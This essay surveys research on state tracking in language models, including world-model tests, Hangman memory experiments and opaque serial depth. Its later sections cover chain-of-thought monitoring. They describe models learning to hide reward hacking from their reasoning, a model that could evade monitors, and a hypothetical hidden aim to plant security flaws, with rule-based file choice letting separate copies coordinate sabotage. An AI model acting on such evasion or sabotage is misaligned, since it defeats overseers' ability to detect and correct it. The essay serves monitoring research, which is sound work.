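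The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Both methods gave the right six states at the lengths used in training, but models that used the associative method generally did better on longer sequences. The parity models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right, so their six states had partly collapsed into two.

The results also affect where to look for a state. In the middle layers of an associative model, the vector at a position represents the effect of the last few rearrangements but not yet the current order. A probe for the order would fail there even if the model was on its way to computing it correctly.

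### Testing models with Myhill–Nerode

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the theorem into a test for trained models. They first show why checking the next token is not enough. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the state is the number of discs in each column. A model that picks columns uniformly at random has no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 discs, more than 99 percent of its moves are legal. In a smaller example, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to distinguish two boards, although a well-chosen continuation of four moves can.

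Their test therefore uses longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent. The test has two parts. Compression measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether the model finds the continuations that separate two different states.

The transformers were trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection plus the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise, or random walks. In the table, precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model finds.

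| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the model's routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

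The scores roughly predicted how well the models performed after detours. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the shortest-path model completed a valid route only 6 percent of the time. The random-walk model was almost unaffected at that rate, and still completed a valid route 51 percent of the time when they replaced 75 percent of the turns.

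They also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53. They write that no model exceeded 40 percent, which contradicts that score. These models are out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models further on small artificial datasets. In the simplest version, they gave every state a random label of 0 or 1 and looked at how the models labeled new inputs. A model organized around the true states should give the same label to two histories in the same state and, across many datasets, often give different labels to histories in different states. For the board game Othello, the models tended instead to group positions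 by their legal next moves. This is the same mistake as merging ABC with ACB because both show A on the left.

Teoh and colleagues repeated the taxi experiment with six passes through the random walks instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and one trained with their additional goal scored 0.71. The share of valid routes with random detours rose from 85 to 95 percent. Both compression scores were still well below the 1.00 that the true map would score.

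### Decodable, used, or the state

If researchers find the order of the cups or the position of a taxi inside a network, they might claim that they can decode it from the activations, that the network uses it, or that it is the network's state. The last claim is the strongest, because it means that nothing else about the past affects what comes next.

A probe can support only the claim about decoding. Even for that claim, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require the probe to be simple, usually linear. A powerful probe could take a record of the swaps and compute the order of the cups itself. They also ask whether an equally simple probe could read the same property directly from the input. If it could, the network need not have learned anything. For example, a probe can decode the latest swap from a network's activations,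 but it could also read that swap from the latest token. Many properties may be decodable at once, and as Vafa, Chang and colleagues argue, a probe can't show which of them the model uses.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi model trained on random walks and provided evidence on all three claims. From layer 18 of 48, they could decode 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

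To test whether the model used this information, they stopped the taxi one move from its destination. They subtracted the vector for its actual intersection and added the vector for another, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new location. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it 8 percent of the time with the vectors of random intersections.

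A state also needs a transition rule. The researchers inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. For 76.6 percent of streets, it was the correct next intersection. This is good evidence that the model contains a map and uses it, despite the impression the earlier reconstruction gave.

But the model still failed the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection with the same destination. In every pair, they could decode the correct intersection after both routes, yet the continuations of 94 pairs failed. They attribute the failures to difficult rides, in which the signal for the taxi's position weakens and other intersections' vectors interfere with it. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167,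 although they could still decode the intersection after almost all of the routes.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the test mostly measures how hard the whole ride is, not whether the model has tracked where the two routes ended. This explains the failures, but they still occur. Some may be artifacts of the 1 percent threshold, since a token at 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other would count as a difference. In the rest, the model behaves differently after two routes that end at the same place, so by the Myhill–Nerode criterion the routes leave it in different states. This is probably because the model computes its position partly from earlier positions, which differ between the routes.

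Comparing activations instead of behavior wouldn't settle whether two contexts are the same state. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures compression by how many active neurons two prompts share when they lead to the same state. Prompts that share most of their active neurons could still differ in a small way that matters many tokens later, and different activations could have the same effect, so a small overlap doesn't show that the states differ.

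When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. A weak position signal therefore explains part of the failure, but even with a stronger signal, the model's state included more than the intersection and destination.

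## Can a model keep a secret it has not written down?

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, draws a blank for each letter, and tells the player where each guessed letter appears. A chatbot playing the host typically writes that it has thought of a word and then prints the blanks. The transcript doesn't contain the word, so either the word exists somewhere else or there is no fixed word.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues tried this on three commercial chatbots in November 2025. One was Gemini 3, which shows users a summary of its reasoning. In the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as GALAXY. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave it as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A. The chat itself showed only six blanks, so nothing in it contradicted the answer.

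The user then asked each chatbot to be honest, and all three wrote that they had no stored word. These admissions are weak evidence, because the user had told them to say so if they couldn't see the word in the conversation. The change from GALAXY to JUNGLE is better evidence, though it comes from a single chat.

### What happens to the reasoning text

Gemini had written down GALAXY in its reasoning text, but the software apparently left that text out of the context for the next turn. The network processes reasoning tokens like any other tokens. They are part of the state while they stay in the context, and once the software removes them, the model has to continue without them.

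Many chat systems used to remove the model's reasoning after every turn, partly to save space, but this has been changing quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described conversations in which the software discarded the reasoning at each step. According to OpenAI's current guide, models released before GPT-5.6 leave out the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 models include it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus has kept all earlier reasoning since version 4.5 and Claude Sonnet since version 4.6. Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the Hangman chats, keeps only the current turn's reasoning.

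Other companies' rules vary. Moonshot AI asks developers using its Kimi K3 model to send the reasoning back with each new message, and Google's *Thought signatures* gives the same instruction for an encrypted record of Gemini's reasoning. DeepSeek leaves out earlier reasoning unless the model called a tool, according to its *Thinking Mode*. These rules are for developers, and a company's own chat app can work differently.

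A system that saves its reasoning can still lose a secret. Claude sometimes skips reasoning when a request is simple, which leaves nothing to save. Reasoning may also be lost when a developer switches models. OpenAI carries it over only within a model family, and Anthropic drops it when a developer switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who switched models during a Hangman game could lose the word even though the visible transcript is unchanged. Both companies also encrypt the full reasoning they send to developers, so a developer may be storing part of the state without being able to read it.

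A newer experiment suggests the discarded text can matter a lot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test on puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. The benchmark's standard software deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent this way. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model scored 38.3 percent and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

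The standard software left a record of recent moves with short notes, but this was evidently a poor substitute for the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning may hurt OpenAI's models partly because OpenAI trains them with it kept.

### An impossibility theorem and a host that always plays "jazz"

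Baldelli and colleagues argue that the Hangman failure is unavoidable for what they call a public-only chat agent. Such an agent draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on the visible history and the latest message:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the tasks they consider, the agent privately chooses a secret s at the start, and a fixed rule then gives the correct reply for that secret, the history and the latest message. They state two conditions:

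- **Hidden-state consistency:** for some fixed secret, every reply is the one that the rule gives.
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules of the game single out the secret, the history also fits at least one other secret.

Their theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both when there are two or more possible secrets. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that the history still fits two secrets, s and s′.
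2. Some message from the user requires a different reply for s than for s′.
3. The agent sees the same history and message whichever secret is the true one, so it draws its reply from the same distribution.
4. A single distribution can't always give the correct reply for s and also always give the different correct reply for s′.

The theorem is false as stated, because a host that plays "jazz" in every game is a counterexample. If the player guesses A, the host puts an A in the second blank, and if the player guesses E, it answers that there is none. Its replies depend only on the visible history and the guess, so it is a public-only agent. Every reply is correct for "jazz", which satisfies the first condition. After the player finds the A, the blanks still fit "park" and "cave", so the second condition holds too.

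The proof fails because it treats every word that fits the history as a word the host might have chosen. "Park" is possible as far as the player knows, but this host never chooses it. Step 4 requires the host to answer correctly in a game where the secret is "park", and no such game exists. Always playing "jazz" still counts as choosing a secret under Baldelli and colleagues' definitions, which don't require the choice to be random or to vary. The first condition requires only some fixed secret.

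The host could also vary the word between games by using a rule to derive it from the user's opening message, so that "Let's play Hangman!" leads to one word and "Fancy a game of Hangman?" to another. A player who didn't know the rule couldn't predict the word. The host would still need no memory, because it could reread the message and derive the same word on every turn.

Suppose two runs have exactly the same history, weights and settings, but the secret is supposed to be "jazz" in one and "park" in the other. If the system stores nothing else, the two runs are in the same state, so the next reply and everything after it have the same probabilities in both. The supposed difference between the secrets can't affect anything. Cached activations don't distinguish the runs, since the same text produces the same cache. A saved random seed could, but it would be stored in addition to the history.

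A host without memory can, however, imitate a secret that varies between games. If the only possible words are "jazz" and "fizz", each equally likely, the host can flip a coin when the player guesses the letter A. The coin decides whether it answers yes, which leaves only "jazz", or no, which leaves only "fizz". The transcript then determines the word for the rest of the game. Each possible transcript is exactly as likely as it would be with an honest host, who chooses the word at the start. With more words, the host has to give each reply with the same probability as an honest host would, given the history so far.

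A transcript of a single game therefore cannot prove that the word existed before the first guess. Testing this requires copying the game at some point and continuing it in more than one way.

### Copying the game

Suppose a tester copies the game before the first guess and asks "Is it jazz?" in one copy and "Is it fizz?" in the other. A host with a stored word says yes in exactly one copy. The host that flips coins says yes in both copies a quarter of the time and no in both another quarter of the time.

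Baldelli and colleagues built their experiment around this kind of test. A simple program played Hangman against a model for four turns, and then the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate and required a yes or no. All five candidates fit the game so far, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and had not given the word away during the game.

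In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered a medical student's questions about symptoms. This is closer to how people might use a chatbot in medical training. If the model changed the illness halfway through, it could mislead the student without anyone noticing.

The researchers tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, both open-weight model families, in 50 games per condition. The table gives the percentage of games passed.

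| | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hangman** | | | | |
| Visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Private notes, updated when the model decides | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| **Hidden illness** | | | | |
| Visible conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
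| Earlier reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |
| Private notes, updated when the model decides | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |

The researchers gave the system private notes, a short text that the player couldn't see. In one version, a separate call to the model revised the notes after every reply, using the reasoning behind that reply. (The table shows the variant that rewrote the notes completely each time.) In one game, the notes listed the secret word as "planet", along with the guessed letters, the current pattern and the remaining lives. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the reasoning.

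These notes are hidden only from the user. The software puts them into the model's prompt, so they are part of the context like any other text. The experiment shows that models are much more consistent when the part of the context hidden from the user contains the secret, but not that a model can keep a secret outside its context.

Four existing memory systems for chatbots didn't help with Hangman, scoring between 0 and 14 percent. They are designed to store facts from the conversation. In one game, a system called Mem0 recorded which letters the user wanted to guess but not a secret word, because the conversation had never contained one.

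Memory wasn't always enough either. Qwen3 32B never passed more than 20 percent of the games on the illness task with any kind of memory, probably because it tended to name the illness in its replies. The scores are also fairly noisy. When the researchers repeated the Hangman test with GPT-OSS 120B and copied the game after 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns, the version that kept its reasoning passed 94 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent in the main experiment. The version without memory still passed only 8 to 18 percent of the time.

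A pass doesn't prove that the system stored anything, because the host that always plays "jazz" would pass every time. This may explain some of the successes without memory. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, often named sarcoidosis as its illness, so its copies may sometimes have chosen it independently. Mem0 raised this model's score on the illness task from 26 to 50 percent, although Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such systems do no better than plain models.

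A favorite answer isn't enough, though. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B had the strongest preference of the four models, for "planet", but without memory it passed only 12 percent of the games. To pass, it also had to answer every letter guess as if the word were "planet" and reject all other candidates, but it often said yes to several candidates.

### A number between one and ten

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game that needs no copied conversations. The user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and a fixed reply confirms that it has. The user then asks whether it is one particular number. The researchers asked 17 models about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate trials.

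Suppose a model chooses one of ten numbers before it sees the question, and answers honestly. If asked whether its number is 4, it says yes exactly when it chose 4, so the probability of a yes is the probability that it chose 4. The same is true of the other numbers. Since it chose exactly one of them, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to one.

For seven models the sum was zero, because they said no in all 2,000 trials. That is a reasonable guess for a model without a number, since "no" would be right nine times in ten. DeepSeek-R1 had a sum of 0.64. Three models came fairly close to one: Llama-3.1-8B with 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama-3.1-405B with 1.195. (The paper gives −0.005 for another model, which must be an error, since frequencies can't add up to a negative number.)

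A sum far from one rules out an honest stored choice, but a sum of one doesn't establish it. The same version of GPT-4o had a sum of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so its result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence.

Two kinds of player would get a sum of exactly one without storing anything. One always says yes to 7 and no to everything else. GPT-4o came close to this at a temperature of 0.1, saying yes to 7 in 89.5 percent of trials, to 6 in 8.5 percent, and almost never to any other number. The other says yes to each number with a probability of 10 percent. If a tester asked it about all ten numbers in separate copies of one conversation, it would say yes exactly once in only 39 percent of such tests, and not at all in 35 percent.

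To show that a system has stored a choice, a tester would need exactly one yes across the copies of each conversation. The number that gets the yes would also have to vary between conversations with the same visible text. Otherwise the model could be deriving its number from the text each time.

In the second experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model claims to have picked an object and answers up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The game ends early if no object on the researchers' list fits all the answers. GPT-4o lasted 74.55 questions on average and got through all 250 in 13.5 percent of games. GPT-4o mini lasted 41.43 questions on average and never got through all 250.

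The contradictions probably come mostly from mistakes in comparing objects, although Huang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the lack of a stored object. In one of their own checks, they told GPT-4o which object it had at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, and it still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games. Even rare mistakes add up over a long game. A model that gets 99.5 percent of comparisons right has only a 29 percent chance of answering 250 questions without a mistake.

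Their third experiment is based on a magic trick. The model has to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then move and remove numbers as instructed. It sets one number aside along the way, and if it follows the steps correctly, the last number left always matches it. Without written reasoning, most models succeeded less than 6 percent of the time, and the best, Llama-3.1-405B, succeeded 26 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded every time. But the trick works for any four numbers, and a model can invent them at the end and work through all the steps then, so success doesn't show that it had chosen any numbers when it first claimed to.

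These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Because the reply in the number game was fixed, the reasoning models apparently had no earlier reasoning to consult. The results are therefore a poor guide to current systems that keep reasoning between turns, but the argument about identical histories applies to any system that stores only the history.

### Aims that need no memory

Huang and colleagues' conclusion that language models react to the text so far and are not "proactive planners" doesn't follow from a missing memory. The "jazz" host has no record of its word, yet every reply is consistent with it, and a hidden aim could work the same way. Suppose training has given a model a tendency to put security flaws into code written for a particular company. On every turn, the company's name is in the context, and the same weights produce the same tendency. The model doesn't need to remember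 a decision or write the aim down, so deleting its reasoning, restarting the server or opening a new chat would not remove the tendency.

A model without private memory would have trouble with a plan that depends on a random choice. If it silently picked one of twenty files at random to sabotage, it could not know on the next turn which one it had picked. But it could avoid this by following a rule, such as choosing the longest file. The model could then arrive at the same file on a later turn, as could another copy with the same text, without any communication. The favorite words in the Hangman experiment suggest that separate runs do sometimes converge like this. They also suggest that the models tested were bad at acting consistently on such a choice, though more capable models may not be.

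An investigator can test whether a model's suspicious behavior depends on a stored plan by deleting its private notes and earlier reasoning, then having it continue from the visible text. If the behavior stops, it probably depended on something in the deleted text. If it continues, the model may be recreating the aim behind it from its weights and the remaining context. To find out what triggers the aim, the investigator could change parts of that context, such as a company's name, and see whether the behavior stops.

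## What does the text tell a monitor about the state?

An ordinary transformer can continue a run from the text alone if the whole text is in its window. A monitor, a person or program that watches a model for signs of unwanted behavior, has to learn from the same text what the model is computing and what is driving its answer. The text may reveal very little about either.

### A list that leaves out the working

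Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. To get 42, write the first five numbers forwards and backwards, multiply the ones that line up, and add the products:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

Suppose a program computes one number per call and sees only the target and the list so far. The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 is all it needs to continue, so the list is its state. But the list doesn't include the five products the program adds to get the next number, 42, or show which rule the program follows. Another program could write the same list and get 42 by multiplying 14 by 3, because number n in the sequence, counting from zero, is always (4n − 2)/(n + 1) times the one before.

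A program can also write less. Levy and colleagues describe a variation in which each call computes two numbers and writes down only the second, so the list becomes 1, 5, 42. The next call works out the missing numbers again. (They print the intermediate values as 1, 2, 5, which doesn't fit their description.)

In the last version, the program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each call it subtracts 10 from every number, does the usual calculation and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42. Someone who read the list literally would see wrong numbers followed by a right answer.

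An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Levy and colleagues use their Catalan programs to prove that reasoning text doesn't have to be faithful, which is weaker than their claim that it is not. The experiments they cite go further. In some, models left out factors that had influenced their answers, and in others, researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly. Even so, most reasoning text could be fairly informative, and the way transformers work gives a reason to expect that some of it is.

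### Why long reasoning has to surface

In a transformer, information can move up from one block to the next, and attention can carry it to a later token on the way, but it can't move down. Through the cache, a result that block 7 computes at one position can affect a later position only from block 8 upwards. Information can get from the top of the network back to the bottom only when the software picks a token and feeds it in again.

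GPT-2-small has twelve blocks, so an intermediate result can pass through at most twelve before it has to go through a token. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than twelve blocks can perform, the model has to write some of its intermediate results into the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) sum this up in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

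Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the argument measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a whole run as one circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and mark the points where a person can read the output, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. For example, adding eight numbers contributes three steps rather than seven, because a circuit can add pairs at the same time.

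Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one within a size limit. Without the limit, a huge lookup table would make every model look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the function within the limit gives an upper bound on the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Longer texts raise the bounds only slightly, by 8 steps per doubling for the smallest model.

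### Which tokens count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points researchers mark as readable. To decide whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the output at that point, or looking at what training optimized that output to do.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, take the latter approach. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and set three conditions for tokens to count:

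- The model learned to produce these tokens by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code and images as well as ordinary text.
- Developers haven't enlarged the set of possible outputs with vectors, blends of tokens or new symbols that have no human meaning.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its activations as text.

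They add that no training signal may flow backwards through the tokens as if they were continuous numbers. Such a signal could gradually reshape the tokens into whatever pattern most helped the next layer, regardless of what the words mean.

An engineer can check all this from the design and the training plan before training starts, but the measure doesn't account for much of what happens during training. If ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, garbles its reasoning, the tokens still count as readable. A model that drifted into the shifted Catalan code this way would have the same depth as before. Low depth therefore means that the reasoning must pass through words with a human origin, though those words may lose their human meaning.

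### A worked comparison

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. GPT-2-small has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and a window of 1,024 tokens, so its depth is about 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. We can imagine three versions of it, one that answers immediately, one that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, and one that reasons in 1,000 latent steps.

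| Version | Reasoning steps | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0 | 804 |
| Written reasoning | 1,000 | 804 |
| Latent reasoning | 1,000 | about 804,000 |

The written and latent versions can do equally long calculations. At each step, the written version feeds only one token back to the bottom of the network, which carries at most 16 bits and is visible to a monitor. The latent version feeds back 768 numbers at each step and shows no words until the end.

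Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning whose depth exceeded 17,000. A latent version of an early model with 124 million weights would be about 47 times as deep as the deepest of these. Ordinary growth adds much less depth. Doubling the width of GPT-2-small's vectors would add 48 steps, or 6 percent.

A model can also carry a hidden state without being deep. Mamba passes a set of numbers from token to token, but its updates don't have to be computed one at a time. One can combine them in pairs, then in groups of four and so on, much as some models did with the rearrangements of the cups. Redwood Research therefore puts Mamba's depth only moderately above a transformer's. If a recurrent network's updates don't combine this way, its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

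### What the depth argument leaves out

A model can do anything that fits into one forward pass without writing it out. That may include much of what a monitor looks for, such as adopting an answer that the user suggested or deciding to cheat on a test. A depth of 11,662 is an upper bound on the length of a chain of very simple operations, and nobody knows how many human-sized thoughts that equals.

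Depth also doesn't measure how much work a model does in parallel. A transformer can weigh many options at once, at every position in the text, without adding depth. Some tasks that people do one step at a time, such as tracking the rearranged cups, can be done in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that some problems, including a general form of planning, probably need long sequences of steps, though this rests on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory.

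Even when a result has to pass through the text, the argument doesn't guarantee that a reader will recognize it there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the point Levy and colleagues make with the Catalan list, that a token is a snapshot of part of the state and not the algorithm. But they think reasoning text often explains more than that, because models learned to write by imitating people who were explaining themselves. Their measure of depth doesn't capture this effect of training.

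### How often the text gives the reason away

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they often do so on easier ones too. The group calls this opportunity to monitor fragile because both reasons could stop holding. Latent reasoning would remove the need to write. More training that rewards only correct answers could make the text drift from ordinary language, and rewarding text that looks good could teach models to leave out reasoning that looks bad.

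Early results were encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. They used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. Monitoring the model's reasoning caught far more hacks than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

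In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a broader set of tests at OpenAI. In some, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the prompt was changed. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps led to a correct answer, or predict some property of the response. Reasoning text again helped more than actions alone. During two large training runs, monitorability did not fall on average, but it did fall on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, such as science questions with a hint.

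The depth argument would predict that exception. In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, Dhoot reports the same pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often used simple hints without acknowledging them, and unfaithful reasoning occurred mostly on easy tasks. So a single figure for how often models disclose their reasons would mean little because it would depend on the tasks' difficulty.

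A model can write out a long calculation that it needs for a hard task and still never mention a simple motive, such as pleasing the user. The depth argument gives a monitor reason to expect the calculation in the text, but much less reason to expect the motive.

### What training on the text did

Google has estimated what can happen when training acts directly on a model's reasoning text (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). It analyzed an existing small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process could access the model's reasoning and put pressure on it.

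Over the course of training, features that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

These figures measure different things. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8 to 63.6 percent, a much smaller drop than 61 percent. The model probably also used fewer telltale words when it still mentioned a hack. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the suspicious features, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

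In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This single comparison is fairly good evidence that direct pressure on the text made the mentions disappear. The pressure made the text less revealing, but the solutions looked no more honest. This was possible because the hacks evidently didn't depend on the missing words. Words that a calculation depends on should be harder to train away without also damaging the calculation.

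Training may teach a model to leave misbehavior out of its reasoning even if the training process never sees that reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on toy tasks, researchers penalized a model only for admitting in its final output that it had cheated, and its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. The same weights produce both kinds of text, so a habit that training instills in one can spread to the other.

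### A model that is harder to read

OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)|the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Astra's reasoning reportedly contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than the reasoning of earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the two conditions OpenAI tested. The researchers left the model alone in one and gave it an incentive to evade the monitor in the other.

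OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Astra's control over its reasoning text may matter more than its depth, because a model that can choose its words freely can leave out whatever it doesn't need to write. OpenAI had found that earlier models struggled to change how they reasoned in writing, even when told that they were being monitored, and that they struggled more as their reasoning got longer. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score for this kind of control rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra.

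Forkast also reports that Astra uses a recurrent design, which would make it deeper. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have contributed to the drop, but the cause remains unclear. Even a threefold increase would be far smaller than the thousandfold jump in the worked comparison.

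### Is language special?

Tokens don't have to be in English to carry state. They are useful for this partly because they are discrete. A small rounding error disappears when the software picks a token, unless the error changes which token it picks, and another copy of the model can continue from the same list of tokens. The shifted Catalan code has both advantages. It also needs only a few extra steps, because a network can subtract 10 from every number at the same time.

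Levy and colleagues suggest that reasoning text may look like English simply because models learned from English. But that training can also make it hard for a model to adopt a private code. The weights that turn "14" into useful activations were trained on texts in which "14" meant fourteen. To use a private code, the model would have to override those associations or translate around them, and it would have to learn to write and read the code at the same time. Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that pretraining favors text whose ordinary meaning matches the computation, but they leave the question open.

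Evidence from recent models gives this idea some support. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarizes Google's findings as showing that Argon's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If words were arbitrary containers for state, changing them shouldn't hurt performance so much. The drop could also come from having to follow an extra instruction, though, so it doesn't prove that the model relies on the words' ordinary meanings.

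Models seem to reason in ordinary language out of a habit from pretraining that their computations have come to depend on. Further training can weaken this habit. Rewarding correct answers favors text that works well as state, whether or not people can follow it, and a more compact code might eventually work better than ordinary language. Developers therefore can't assume that a future model's reasoning will be as readable as today's, even if the model's depth stays the same.

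A monitor can look for private codes by correcting apparent mistakes in the text and letting the model continue. If someone "corrected" the shifted list to 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the program would subtract 10 from each number and get the wrong answer. A model that uses words in their ordinary sense should do at least as well after a real correction. But the plain Catalan program would also pass this test, even though its list leaves out every multiplication.

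## What do activations add for a monitor?

When a model's text doesn't give a monitor enough information, the monitor can use the model's activations instead. Google uses activations to screen requests to its Gemini models, and Anthropic has built a similar system for Claude. In a standard transformer, though, activations add no information about the run beyond the text and the weights, because anyone with both can recompute them.

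### Information that takes work to extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the puzzle precise for BERT, an earlier language model. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If S is a sentence, T is some property of it, and c is any function, the data-processing inequality says that

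I(T; c(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

The activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information than the sentence does about whether "love" is a noun or a verb in "love is blind". If different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost surely true, the activations and the sentence contain exactly the same amount of information about this. Pimentel and colleagues therefore doubted that it made sense to look for such properties in activations, and called for a definition of how easy information is to extract.

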